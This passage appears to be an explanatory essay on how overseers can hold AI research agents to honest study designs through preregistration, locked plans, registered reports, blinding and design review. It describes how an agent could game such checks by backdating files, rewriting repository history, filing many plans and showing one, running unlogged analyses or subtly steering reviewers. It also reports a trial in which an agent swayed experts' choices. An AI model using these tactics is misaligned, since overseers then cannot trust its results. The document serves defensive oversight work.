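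Agents often neglect the last entry, as the missing decision rules and overrun plans in Alizadeh and colleagues' experiment showed. A numerical rule can stop an agent from claiming too much. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, used an AI agent to run a series of registered studies on how many coding errors an AI auditor catches when it reads the same code repeatedly. Under the plan, Dong could say that the gains had run out only if the eighth reading added less than one percentage point. It added 1.93, so Dong reports diminishing returns but no ceiling. Five registered hypotheses in the series failed under their own rules. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, also report a null result for a registered hypothesis about whether two AI agents fail together less often when their models come from different companies. Without registration,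 nobody outside the project would notice if such a hypothesis were left out of the paper.

### Extra choices when the subjects are AI systems

The invented study is an experiment on language models, so it involves choices that a study of people does not. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) sorts these choices into seven groups. The right-hand column below applies each group to the invented study.

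| Group | Choices that Vaccaro lists | How an agent could tilt the invented study |
|---|---|---|
| Agent selection | Model version, temperature, inference budget | Give the new model more room to reason before it answers |
| Scaffolding and environment | Memory, tools, system messages | Clear the conversation between questions for one model only |
| Prompts | Wording, examples, order of instructions | Rephrase the questions until the gap widens |
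| Experimental design | Tasks, items, number of samples | Pick scenarios in which the old model often lies |
| Response processing | Parsing, refusals, retries | Ask again whenever the new model's answer is unclear |
| Analysis | Outcome, aggregation, test, outliers | Average over scenarios or over answers, whichever looks better |
| Reporting | Selective reporting, undisclosed pilots | Leave out the test sets that showed no change |

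Temperature, in the first row, controls how random a model's choice of words is. Few of these settings have an agreed default, and changing one takes seconds and costs pennies.

To show how far such settings can move a result, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant first number pull a later estimate towards it. The experiment crossed nine models, three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, giving 2,430 versions. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6 on the index Vaccaro used. The models' scores ran from below zero, meaning estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher could pick three models that agreed and present them as a robustness check. Vaccaro offers this as an illustration and draws no conclusion about anchoring itself. Some of the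 spread probably reflects real differences between models and questions.

Researchers using Vaccaro's template specify the exact model identifiers, the verbatim text of every prompt, the limits on tokens and retries, how they will handle refusals, and the version and prompt of any model used as a judge. Researchers who plan to test several models must name them all beforehand and report every one. They can also register a set of versions and a rule for combining the results.

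Vaccaro quotes Horton, Filippas and Manning, who see little benefit in preregistration "when it costs $1 and 30 seconds to run an experiment". The argument is that a registered human experiment is informative because it is too expensive for anyone to run 50 times. Vaccaro replies that low costs make registration more necessary, because cost used to be the only limit on how many versions a researcher could try. A related objection is that published code is enough, since anyone can rerun a cheap experiment. But rerunning the code reproduces only the version the researcher chose and doesn't show which versions came before it. Vaccaro's position is stronger on both points when the overseer sees only a finished report. An overseer who can afford to run many versions independently needs the registration less.

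### Who holds the timestamp and the data

In several recent AI papers, the date of the analysis plan comes from the researchers' own records. For *Scientific Agents* (2026), the plan was a local file dated about 35 minutes before the first main run, and it entered version control only the next morning. The plan for *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026) was never registered, so readers have to rely on the dated history of a code repository. Other researchers compute a hash of the plan, a short string derived from a file's contents that changes if anyone edits the file. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), the hashes identify the plans but do not prove when they were written. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) uses the term "pre-specified" for a plan that was hashed but not filed publicly.

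This candour is useful, and a reader may well trust these researchers. An agent's timestamp is harder to trust, because an agent with full control of its computer can change a file's date or rewrite a repository's history. The timestamp should come from a system the agent cannot write to after filing the plan, such as a public registry or a server that the overseer runs. A hash of the plan is enough if the agent sends it to the overseer before the study starts.

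A reliable timestamp shows that the plan existed by a certain time, but not that nobody had looked at the data before then. For *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) posted a plan after collecting their data and before analysing them. They could not prove this order, so they ask readers to treat the study as exploratory.

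An overseer can ensure that an agent fixes its analysis plan before seeing the data by controlling the agent's access. In the invented study, the overseer would keep the agent from accessing the pool of scenarios and the trained models, and would draw the 1,000 scenarios only after receiving the plan. If the data already exist, the overseer can give the agent the names and formats of the variables but withhold the outcomes until the plan is locked.

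Plans also need a procedure for change. A judge model may disappear from the market halfway through, or a statistical assumption may turn out to be false. Vaccaro suggests writing foreseeable changes into the plan as rules, for instance that the researchers will switch to harder items if accuracy in a pilot exceeds 90%. For changes that nobody foresaw, the safest record is one that allows additions and no deletions. Dong numbers each amendment. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (2026) has append-only amendments and an index of which version governs which analysis. Each entry should give the date, the reason, and which results the agent had already seen. That last item matters most, because replacing judge A before any labels exist is harmless, whereas replacing it after 400 labels may be steering. When a result prompts a new question, the agent can file a second plan before the follow-up starts,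 as the researchers did several times in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*

### How CONFIRM enforces a plan

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built these steps into *CONFIRM*, software for brain-imaging studies. It lets a language model propose an analysis, but fixed code determines what is reported.

The language model first turns a research question into a machine-readable plan with six parts: the estimand, the data for discovery, separate data for replication, the variables to adjust for, the number of tests, and the thresholds a result must meet. One example question is whether the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, is smaller in people with Alzheimer's disease. The plan uses one collection of brain scans for discovery and another for replication. It includes a prediction that the difference will be negative, adjusts for age, sex, head size, site and scanner, and specifies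 a single comparison.

Software then checks that every required field is present, computes a hash and locks the plan before reading any outcome data. Fixed scripts fit the models. The language model receives the results only to summarize them, and a further check discards any number in the summary that differs from the record. Five rules, which Wei and colleagues call gates, determine whether the claim stands.

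| Gate | What a claim needs in order to pass |
|---|---|
| Search history and multiplicity | A documented search, and significance after correction for every test |
| Measured confounds | No site, scanner, field-strength or software variable that is linked to the predictor but missing from the analysis |
| Power | At least an 80% chance of detecting a reference effect, by default 0.3 standard deviations |
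| Analytic stability | The same direction, and significance, in at least 60% of alternative analyses |
| Independent replication | The same direction, and p below 0.05, in every replication data set |

For a claim about a single brain measure, the stability gate runs 24 alternative analyses, covering every combination of head size (included or omitted), site (included or omitted), three treatments of outliers and two types of regression. Users choose one of three standards before seeing results. Screen applies the first two gates, Replicate adds the replication gate, and Full applies all five.

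The correction in the first gate uses an effective number of tests:

M_eff = max(declared tests, logged tests, observed tests)

Declared tests are those in the plan, logged tests are those in the agent's interaction history, and observed tests are the brain measures that the scripts fitted. Because the formula takes the largest of the three counts, an agent gains nothing by declaring too few tests. For a single measure, CONFIRM applies a Bonferroni correction, dividing the usual threshold of 0.05 by M_eff. If none of the tests has a real effect to find, the chance that one or more will pass is then at most 5%.

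Suppose the agent in the invented study declared one test, but its log shows that it ran all 36 paths. M_eff is then 36, and the threshold falls to 0.05/36, or about 0.0014. The reported p-value of 0.03 fails, as would a p-value of 0.02. With 120 deceptive answers under the old method, the new one would have needed 77 or fewer to pass, not 90. The correction is severe because it ignores the overlap between paths. But even if the 36 paths behaved like only three independent tests, the threshold would be about 0.017, and both p-values would still fail.

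The formula counts only logged runs. If an agent tries an analysis without logging it, M_eff does not change, so an overseer also has to look for undeclared runs as part of checking the full record of the work.

### How well CONFIRM worked, and what it lost

Wei and colleagues tested CONFIRM on NeuroClaimBench, a collection of 489 claims that software can check against real brain scans. It includes 150 claims with a deliberate flaw, such as drawing patients and healthy volunteers mostly from different scanning sites, or picking a result from a wide search. For other claims, language models and human experts judged whether the published literature supported them. The table covers the 150 flawed claims and the 46 literature-based claims that every method could handle.

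| Method | Share of the 150 flawed claims accepted | Literature-supported claims accepted, out of 31 | Unsupported claims accepted, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule from an earlier system, VERITAS | 38% | 20 | 6 |
| Panel of three AI critics | 23% | 15 | 2 |
| Single AI judge | 29% | 17 | 3 |
| Any result with p below 0.05 in every data set | 28% | 16 | 2 |
| CONFIRM, Screen | 3% | 19 | 6 |
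| CONFIRM, Replicate | 1% | 15 | 2 |
| CONFIRM, Full | 0% | 15 | 2 |

Wei and colleagues' main result is that CONFIRM supports at most 3% of flawed claims and recovers up to 61% of supported ones. Both figures come from Screen, which also accepted 6 of the 15 claims that the literature does not support. Full accepted only 2 of those 15 and none of the flawed claims, but it recovered 48% of the supported ones. The differences in the last two columns are uncertain because there are so few literature-based claims.

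The fall from 23–38% to 3% or less is large, but it is weak evidence about preregistration itself, because every method in the table judged the same frozen claims. The experiment compares ways of reaching a verdict, not locked plans with open ones. Most of the gap came from claims in which site was confounded with diagnosis. The other methods accepted 79% to 100% of these, and the AI judges did so even though their evidence included the link between site and diagnosis. When Wei and colleagues removed the confound gate from Full, acceptance of flawed claims rose by 24 percentage points. Removing the multiplicity gate changed nothing, perhaps because the stability gate applies the same corrected threshold. The test also favours CONFIRM, because the flawed claims break the requirements that the gates enforce, and a claim with a flaw that no gate checks for would pass.

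Screen missed 12 of the 31 supported claims and Full missed 16. The alternatives missed 11 to 16, so on this set the fixed gates lost few findings that a simpler method would have kept. On a larger set of 51 supported claims, which includes patterns across many brain regions, Full withheld 59%, and 87% of those withheld failed to replicate in the second data set. Wei and colleagues conclude that these published effects do not hold in their data. Some of the effects may still be real, because small samples also make replications fail. When they retested 65 claims that Full had confirmed on held-out data, only 25% passed all five gates again. Another 22 failed on sample size alone.

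In the invented study, a strict threshold makes a real improvement much harder to detect. Suppose the new method cuts deceptive answers from 12% to 9%. With 1,000 questions per model and one declared test, the study has about a 59% chance of detecting the improvement. If the agent runs 36 tests and the overseer corrects for them, the chance falls to about 16%. Raising it to 80% would take roughly 3,400 questions per model, compared with 1,600 for a single test. A company that lets its agent search freely and corrects afterwards will therefore discard most improvements of this size, and may keep using a training method that produces more deception. Registering one test in advance avoids most of that loss.

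CONFIRM also allows a claim to be revised and tested again. It withheld one claim, that healthy older people have larger ventricles (the fluid-filled spaces in the brain), because the scans had been processed with four versions of the software and the version was related to age. The language model was told this and added the software version to the analysis. The revised claim then passed every gate and held up in data kept out of the search. A revision may not change the predictor, the predicted direction or the thresholds, and each new attempt adds to the number of tests. Wei and colleagues also let the model make 10,716 attempts to get the flawed claims through the gates, and none passed. The gates therefore seem to keep an agent from getting flawed claims through by repeated attempts, at least when the log counts every attempt.

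### What preregistration has achieved among humans

Evidence from research by humans suggests that how useful a registration is depends largely on how detailed it is. Brodeur and colleagues collected 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles on randomised trials, published in 15 leading economics journals between 2018 and 2021. In economics, researchers can register a trial without saying how they will analyse the data. Of the 83 registered articles, 44 had a separate analysis plan.

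One method, the caliper test, compares the number of results just above the significance threshold with the number just below it. An excess just above suggests p-hacking or a preference among journals for significant results. Registration alone made no detectable difference on this test. But among registered trials, the share of these borderline results that were significant was about 10 percentage points lower in those with a full plan. A second method estimates how many times as likely a significant result is to be published as a non-significant one. This ratio was 1.65 for registered trials and 1.67 for unregistered ones. Among registered trials, it was 1.38 with a full plan and 2.09 without one.

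This evidence for detailed plans is encouraging but not strong. Brodeur and colleagues had not registered their analysis of plans, and they call it exploratory. The difference disappeared at the weaker 10% threshold for significance. Trials with a plan also did no better on the caliper test than unregistered trials, which may mean that different kinds of researchers choose to register. Results from psychology are less encouraging. In *Preregistration in practice* (2024), van den Akker and colleagues compared 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered. The preregistered studies had no fewer positive results, no smaller effects and no fewer statistical errors, though their researchers more often calculated the required sample size in advance. Vaccaro cites this paper among the evidence that preregistration leads to smaller effects and more null results, although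 it found neither.

The results may be weak partly because researchers depart from their plans. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, examined the first articles to earn a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science*. They found 38 plans but could use only 27, because the others were hard to identify or lacked basic details. Two of the 27 studies followed their plan in full, and one disclosed every change. The other 24 had at least one change that the article did not fully disclose, most often in the statistical analysis (13 studies) or the exclusion criteria (12). The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* similarly reports that 15 of 92 preregistered studies fully kept to their plans.

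Many of these changes were probably innocent. In one disclosed case, researchers tested 81 children instead of the planned 80. Claesen and colleagues also struggled to compare plans with articles because the wording kept changing, for instance from "racial prejudice" to "racial bias". A machine-readable plan removes much of that difficulty because software can list every difference between the plan and the code within seconds. The overseer can then start with exclusions and statistical models, where people departed from their plans most often.

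Even experts in preregistration have claimed it for analyses they had not registered. In 2024 the journal *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted a paper by Protzko and colleagues that reported that new findings in the social sciences replicate well when researchers use rigorous methods. One of the authors was the executive director of the Center for Open Science, a leading advocate of preregistration. Jessica (2024), in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, describes the case as a reviewer in the journal's investigation, which lasted more than seven months. The paper claimed preregistration for its main analyses, but the registered plans did not contain them. It also claimed that the pilot studies were registered, but Jessica found only a handful of registrations. The journal had published the paper even though earlier reviewers complained about missing information on the pilots.

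Anyone could read the plans in that case. An overseer who sees "preregistered" in an agent's report should open the plan and look for the line that corresponds to the main claim. If there is no such line, the claim is exploratory, even if the agent registered other analyses.

### How a locked plan can still mislead

Locking a plan preserves any bias already in it. If the agent in the invented study registers a baseline at its old published settings, the hash will match, M_eff will be 1, and the unfair comparison will pass with a convincing p-value. A partial solution, based on the confound gate in CONFIRM, is to write a fixed rule for each known way of biasing a study. For example, the company could reject any plan that gives the two training methods different tuning budgets. To catch problems that nobody has anticipated, a reviewer has to read the plan before the study starts.

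An agent can also explore first and register afterwards. It could train small copies of both models, try all 36 paths and file a plan for the best one. Vaccaro asks researchers who use the template to disclose their pilots, including how many prompts and models they tried and whether early results shaped the hypotheses. Vaccaro concedes that a researcher can lie, but argues that a written statement makes lying riskier. When the researcher is an agent, the overseer can check the statement against its logs.

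The harm a pilot does depends on why an analysis path looked good in it. If the path looked good by luck, its advantage will usually disappear in fresh data, and the new p-value is valid. But if it looked good because judge A is lenient towards the new model's writing style, the advantage will persist however many new questions the agent asks.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a remedy for p-hacking when a language model does the measuring. The researcher tries out the procedure on current models, registers it with a list of eligible future models, and runs the final analysis on the first eligible model released afterwards. Because that model does not exist at registration, nobody can tune a prompt to it. They tested the idea on two tasks with known answers. In one, models looked for AI-written text among peer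 reviews from 2020, before such text was common. In the other, models judged which of two days' food had fewer calories, where neither day was lower on average. They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. When a combination produced a false effect on one model, the effect did not recur on the next model 73.9% of the time in the first task and 72.7% in the second. They then registered the experiment itself and waited for a new model, on which 6 of 7 false effects disappeared.

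In roughly a quarter of cases, the false effect persisted after the model changed. Some of the effects that disappeared may have been chance results to begin with. The calorie task used 100 pairs of days and counted 53% as a false effect, which random guessing would reach about 31% of the time. The method is still worth using in the invented study, where the company could register that the judge will be the next eligible model to appear. It would not help with the untuned baseline, which is unrelated to the judge.

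Public data pose a different problem because the agent's training may have covered them. Thomas and colleagues point out that preregistration protects a study only if the data do not yet exist when the researcher commits to a plan. An agent trained on dozens of papers about the immigration survey may have learned which measures of immigration favour which conclusion. It can then write a plan that favours either side, even if it never has access to the file. The surest remedy is to collect new data, and the next best is to use records that nobody has published on. If neither is possible, the overseer should treat the plan as if the agent wrote it after seeing the results.

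An agent can also file many plans and show only one. If it filed 36 plans, each declaring a single test, every plan would have a genuine timestamp, and the one that succeeded would look perfect on its own. Human researchers could do the same, but writing 36 detailed plans would take them weeks. The overseer can prevent this by running the registry, barring the agent from using any other, and counting every plan on the same question as a test. The threshold in the invented study then returns to 0.0014. CONFIRM applies the same principle to its follow-up searches, where each new hypothesis raises the test count for every hypothesis.

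Vague plans are probably the most common weakness. In the registered articles that Brodeur and colleagues read, about a third of the estimates concerned outcomes that the registration did not mention. Other registrations named an outcome as broad as "health outcomes", which covers almost anything a trial might measure. Requiring a format prevents empty fields but not imprecise entries. An agent could enter "rate of deceptive answers", pass the format check, and still be free to decide whether refusals count after seeing the labels. The overseer can prevent this by asking for the analysis code along with the plan and running it on made-up data before releasing the real data, because the code cannot run until someone has decided how to handle refusals.

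## Reviewing the design before any results exist

A registry stores whatever a researcher files, including a plan with an unfair comparison. To stop such a plan, someone has to read it before the study starts and have the power to reject it. Registered reports, which the neuroscience journal *Cortex* introduced in 2013, give reviewers that power. Reviewers judge the question and the design, and the journal decides whether to publish, before anyone has results.

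### How a registered report works

The researchers first submit their hypotheses, methods and analysis plan, along with their reasons for doing the study. Reviewers ask whether the question is worth answering and whether this design could answer it. They can demand changes or reject the plan. If they are satisfied, the editor grants acceptance in principle, a promise to publish the paper whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the plan.

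After the researchers run the study, the reviewers compare the finished paper with the plan they accepted. They check that the conclusions follow from the registered analyses and that the paper labels any other analysis as exploratory. They are not allowed to reject the paper because the result is null. This second check can also catch changes to the hypotheses. *Selective hypothesis reporting in psychology* compared 459 preregistrations with the articles that followed and found that 52% of the studies had left out a registered hypothesis, 57% had added a new one, and 18% had changed the direction of a prediction.

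A company can use the same procedure with an AI research agent, with the overseer in the role of the journal. In the invented study of deceptive answers, suppose the agent plans to compare the new training method with the old one at its published settings. A first-stage reviewer can send the plan back and ask for an equally thorough search for good settings for both methods. If that search lowers the old method's rate of deceptive answers from 12% to 9.5%, the new method's 9% is only half a percentage point better. With 1,000 questions per model, the p-value is about 0.70, so the company has no clear evidence of an improvement. The reviewer can also ask for more questions, since a test with 1,000 per model could easily miss a real improvement.

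Acceptance in principle also changes the consequences of a null result. A null result may prevent a human researcher from publishing, and it may lower an agent's score, which the company may then use in training. Under this format, the overseer approves the design first and then judges the agent only on how faithfully it carries out the plan. This offers little protection if the company later trains the agent on users' ratings and users prefer positive results.

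Reviewers of registered reports often ask for checks that should succeed whether or not the hypothesis is true, so that a null result is informative. The agent in the invented study could mix in 100 answers that people have already classified, half of them deceptive, and require judge A to label at least 90 correctly. If the judge fails, nobody should interpret the comparison between the training methods.

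### What happened in psychology

Registered reports contain far fewer positive results than ordinary papers. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared the 71 psychology registered reports published by November 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. Among the ordinary papers, 96% reported support for their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of the registered reports.

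The first figure is hard to reach without some selection. If half of all tested hypotheses are true, and studies detect 80% of the true ones while 5% of the false ones test positive by chance, we would expect 42.5% of results to be positive (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.05). Even if every hypothesis were true, studies would need a 96% chance of detecting each effect to match the share of positive results in the ordinary papers.

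Scheel and colleagues consider it plausible that registered reports reduced publication bias, false positives or both. But researchers may choose the format when they expect a null result. Of the 71 registered reports, 41 were replications, often of findings that someone already doubted. Replications explain only a small part of the gap, since half of the 30 original studies had positive results, compared with 96% of standard reports. Studies too small to find anything would also lower the share of positive results, so a low share does not prove that the designs were good.

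Soderberg, Errington and colleagues (2021), in *Initial evidence of research quality of registered reports*, asked 353 researchers to rate papers from a set of 29 registered reports and 57 comparison papers in psychology and neuroscience on 19 criteria. The difference between the two formats could range from −4 to +4. Registered reports scored about one point higher for the rigour of their methods and of their analysis, and 0.66 points higher for overall quality. The two formats did not clearly differ on novelty and creativity, which partly answers the worry that early review favours dull research.

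Neither comparison isolates the effect of the format, because nobody assigned researchers to it at random. People who choose early review may already be more careful, and the raters may have recognised the format and approved of it. *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature* (O’Mahony, 2023) describes a database that pairs registered reports with closely matched ordinary papers. Matching can make the two groups similar in topic or journal, but it cannot easily account for how careful the researchers were or how much they believed in their hypothesis.

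How much review adds to a registered plan is even less certain. Schäfer and Schwarz (2019), in *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research*, found similar average effects in registered reports (0.18) and in papers that were only preregistered (0.22). Effect size is a crude measure of bias, and researchers again chose which format to use. None of this research addresses an overseer's narrower question of whether a reviewer who reads a biased design will notice the bias.

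### Whether AI reviewers notice a flawed design

*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) tested this on machine-learning experiments. Language models wrote proposals of about 1,000 words describing experiments from 981 papers that leading conferences had selected for talks or special mention. A model then added one methodological flaw to a copy of each proposal, typically changing 2% of the text, or about 20 words. This produced 1,858 pairs of sound and tampered proposals.

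The flaws resemble those an agent might use to steer a study. The largest category, at 20.5%, was confounded comparisons, in which a second factor changes along with the one under test. Other categories included measures that do not match the claim and training methods that learn from the test data. The category most like the untuned baseline was unfair comparisons, in which one side gets more tuning, more information or a more generous scoring rule.

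Each AI reviewer saw the research question and both versions, and had to pick the sounder one. Ebadian and colleagues gave credit only if the reviewer chose correctly twice, once with each version shown first, so guessing would score 25%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%, while its earlier Opus 4.6 scored 43%. Claude Fable 5 declined to judge 7.8% of the pairs and scored 79.6% on the rest. Stronger models did better than weaker ones on every type of flaw, though the pattern was less clear among the leading models.

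Many of the errors came from giving a flaw the wrong weight after noticing it. The reviewers often answered correctly when the two versions of a design were shown in one order and incorrectly when the order was reversed. The correct answer usually came when the sound version was first. In 85.5% of these split cases, the reasoning behind the correct answer identified the planted flaw and explained why it mattered. One model called it a red flag that a design left failed cases out of a win rate, but praised the exclusion when the order changed.

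The reviewers also rewarded tampered designs for being specific, openly disclosing a problem or following common practice, and they sometimes repeated a proposal's own justification as if it were evidence. An agent gives this kind of justification when it defends an untuned baseline by pointing to earlier papers.

An overseer normally receives one design, with no corrected version to compare it to. Ebadian and colleagues therefore also had models score the flawed and corrected versions separately, from 0 to 100, and checked whether the corrected one scored higher. Opus 5 did best but was right only 68.8% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Every model did 4 to 19 percentage points worse than in the side-by-side test.

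On a harder subset of 896 pairs, models did better when told that one design contained a flaw, and better still when told what type of flaw to look for. So "Does either method get more tuning than the other?" is a better question for an AI reviewer than "Is this design sound?" But the hints were always correct. An overseer working through a checklist will mostly ask about flaws that are absent, and the experiment did not measure how many false alarms that would cause. Models also improved without any hint of tampering when they first received separate critiques of both designs, sorted by severity.

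People with graduate training in machine learning checked 210 pairs, one person per pair. Ebadian and colleagues weighted these verdicts to represent the full set and estimated that 86% of all pairs contain a real and serious flaw. The figure was 66% for pairs that three strong models had all failed, so some of the models' apparent mistakes were reasonable disagreements. Before learning which version had been tampered with, the checkers preferred the original in 59% of cases and the tampered version in 35%, and could not decide in the rest. The sample favoured difficult pairs, so these figures do not measure how well people review designs in general, but they suggest that people also find subtle flaws hard to judge.

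It is unclear whether AI reviewers would do better or worse on an agent's real proposals. The benchmark leaves out pairs that were easy for some models, which lowers the scores. But each pair has only one planted flaw, and nobody wrote the flawed version to persuade a reviewer. An agent trying to get its design approved could word it more carefully and spread the bias over several choices that each look harmless. Reviewers of finished analyses face a similar difficulty. Miao and colleagues found that their reviewers passed most of the work of agents with opposing beliefs.

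### Whether approval is an independent judgement

Many companies will want a person to approve the agent's choices. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), the usual assumption is that experts hand over the coding and calculation but still make the decisions that matter. The research behind that article, *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026), tested this assumption in a randomised trial with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what causes what.

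Each participant used Claude Code to evaluate an advisory programme at a fictional farming cooperative and then recommended whether to expand or end it. The work involved five decisions, and *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) reproduces the options.

| Decision | One defensible option | The other |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Crop yield per hectare | Yield relative to operating costs |
| Comparison | Adjust for differences in levels between farms | Compare changes over time (difference-in-differences) |
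| Farms covered | The full membership | Enrolled farms only |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Farms count by production |
| Recommendation | Expand the programme | End it |

For every participant and decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the participants did not know this. The agent had to make an honest case for that option. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, adds that the agent had instructions to change its mind if the data clearly supported the other option.

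On the first four decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with about 50% if they had ignored the agent. One simple interpretation is that the coin determined 72% of the choices and participants made the other 28% on their own, agreeing with the agent by chance in half of those.

When Herdağdelen and colleagues asked participants to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, some almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. We cannot tell from the trial how many were persuaded and how many simply went along. Either way, a signed approval with a sensible written justification is weak evidence that the reviewer reached the decision independently.

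The agent's lean had less direct influence on the final recommendation, shifting it by 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). But the recommendation depends on the analysis. In an exploratory test, the coin flips for the four earlier decisions predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. An overseer who leaves the intermediate choices to an agent and makes only the final decision may therefore give up most of the control.

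The trial is limited because the agent had explicit instructions to take sides and everyone worked on the same artificial data. KIberblick also notes that the participants were new to farming, that almost a third had two years' experience of analysis or less, and that the researchers registered their plan after 17 participants had started. The trial was not a formal review either, since the participants worked alongside the agent for about an hour, whereas an overseer may receive a finished plan and be more detached from it or less patient.

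Agents favor certain options even without such instructions. KIberblick reports that an agent without an assigned lean chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If the participants' deference carries over to ordinary use, those defaults could determine the design of many studies without anyone noticing.

Removing the agent would also have drawbacks. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, 55% of the analyses done without the agent had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it. The agent made the analyses more competent but also moved the judgement calls towards its own side. The aim should be to keep its help with the work while protecting the reviewer's judgement on those choices.

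### Protecting the reviewer's judgement

The simplest remedy is for the reviewer to choose a design before seeing the agent's proposal. In the invented study, the overseer would first ask the reviewer how to set up the old training method. The reviewer would write down an answer and a reason, perhaps that both methods should get the same number of attempts because the company wants to know which one works better at its best. The reviewer would then read that the agent plans to use published settings.

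The trial gives some indirect support for this order. KIberblick reports that the agent stated its preference before the participant did in 77% of decisions, and that in 39% the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. A reviewer who has to write an answer first must take a position. But a prior opinion offers limited protection. When participants had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, 60% switched, 53 percentage points more than when it agreed. The overseer should therefore keep the first answer on file where the agent cannot access it, and ask the reviewer to record which argument changed it. The trial did not test such a record, but keeping one would at least make the agent's influence visible.

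Warning reviewers to be sceptical may do little. *First Impressions* (2026) examined how AI summaries influence people who also read user reviews. Participants generally said they trusted the reviews more, but the summaries were the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked them that way. The summaries also influenced people who had marked them as unhelpful.

Rewarding accuracy looks more promising. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports three studies in which access to AI advice made people less willing to withhold an answer, even when the advice was wrong. Those with money at stake relied on the AI less and overrode it more often, but the advice still made them less willing to admit uncertainty. A company could pay design reviewers for each confirmed flaw they find and let them return a plan marked "cannot tell". That option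 matters for the baseline because a reviewer may not know whether the published settings suit the company's model.

A second remedy, which IT之家 lists among the researchers' own suggestions, is to make the agent argue for both options. For the baseline, it can argue for published settings because they save computing and keep the result comparable with earlier work. It can argue for a fresh search because the new method has had one, so leaving the old method untuned mixes the effect of training with the effect of tuning. With both arguments side by side, a reviewer can see that published settings are useful for comparing the new method with earlier papers, while a fresh search is useful for deciding which method the company should adopt.

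*Agentic Path Maps* (2026) reports a related study of 48 people doing data analysis. Participants rarely thought of alternative analyses themselves, but they were less likely to rely on the agent uncritically when they saw paths it had not taken. The maps of these paths appear after the agent has finished, so the study does not show how well they would work in a first-stage review. An agent can also make a strong case for its preferred option and a weak one for the other. The overseer can reduce this risk by having a second agent, built on another company's model, argue for the option the first agent rejected.

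Blind analysis hides from the analyst which choices favour which result. MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015), in *Blind analysis*, urged other sciences to adopt this practice from particle physics and cosmology. Software alters the data before the analyst sees them, such as by adding a hidden constant to every value or swapping the group labels. The analyst uses the altered data to fix errors, decide on exclusions and choose the statistical model. Once those choices are final, the software reveals the real data and the analyst reports the result, whatever it is.

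Some experimental evidence suggests that blinding helps people keep to a plan. *Comparing Analysis Blinding With Preregistration in the Many-Analysts Religion Project* (Sarafoglou, Hoogeveen and Wagenmakers, 2023) compared 61 teams that preregistered their analysis with 59 that developed it on blinded data. All 120 teams answered the same questions with the same data. The blinded teams departed from their plans less often, and the two methods took about the same time. The experiment did not test whether blinding made the conclusions more accurate.

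A design reviewer usually knows which method the company hopes will win, but the overseer can hide this by relabeling the methods. Suppose the plan is to search over 40 settings for the new method and use only the published setting for the old one. The blinded plan would say that method P gets the best of 40 settings and method Q gets one fixed setting, and the overseer would ask the reviewer whether the comparison is fair. The plan should leave out the word "published", which would reveal that Q is the old method. Without it, the reviewer judges the difference in tuning without the appeal to earlier work.

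Blinding is also useful after the models have answered. The agent may then have to write a rule for unclear labels that nobody foresaw. If the overseer's software randomly renames the two models, the agent can write the rule without knowing which one it helps. The overseer must keep the key, and a model's writing style or refusal rate may still reveal which model it is. This blinding would come too late to fix the untuned baseline, because the unfairness is already in the trained model.

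After these steps, the reviewer could require the agent to try 40 settings for each method. If comparability with earlier work also matters, the agent could run the old method both as earlier work ran it and with tuned settings, but the decision rule should use only the comparison with the tuned version. The extra search uses more computing, which the company should weigh against the risk of adopting a training method that does not help.

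### Designs that pass anyway

Review works best against choices that are clearly worse than an alternative, and does little about defensible choices that happen to favour one side. The agent in the invented study might propose role-played scenarios as its test set for the good reason that they resemble real conversations. If the new method happens to work best in role play, the design also favours that method, and the reviewer may have no way of knowing this before the study runs. One of the human checkers in *Tampered ML* wrote of such a case, "I think both are valid choices, and probably both should be reported".

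Together, such choices can bias a study substantially. The trial used coin flips to choose only between defensible options, yet the flips together predicted most of the recommendations. A reviewer who approves each choice separately could miss this, so it helps to mark which side each one probably favours and then look at the whole list. If a plan had seven choices and each were an independent coin flip, all seven would favour the new method in one study out of 128. Real choices are often related, and the reviewer may misjudge which side they favour, so a one-sided list is a reason to ask more questions, not proof of steering.

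The number of designs to review is a separate problem. At the pace of the agents that Miao and colleagues studied, one agent could finish 96 analyses a day. A person who spends an hour on each design can review eight in a working day, so reviewing one agent's designs could take twelve people. Experiments that train new models take much longer to run, but agents can still write the proposals faster than people can read them.

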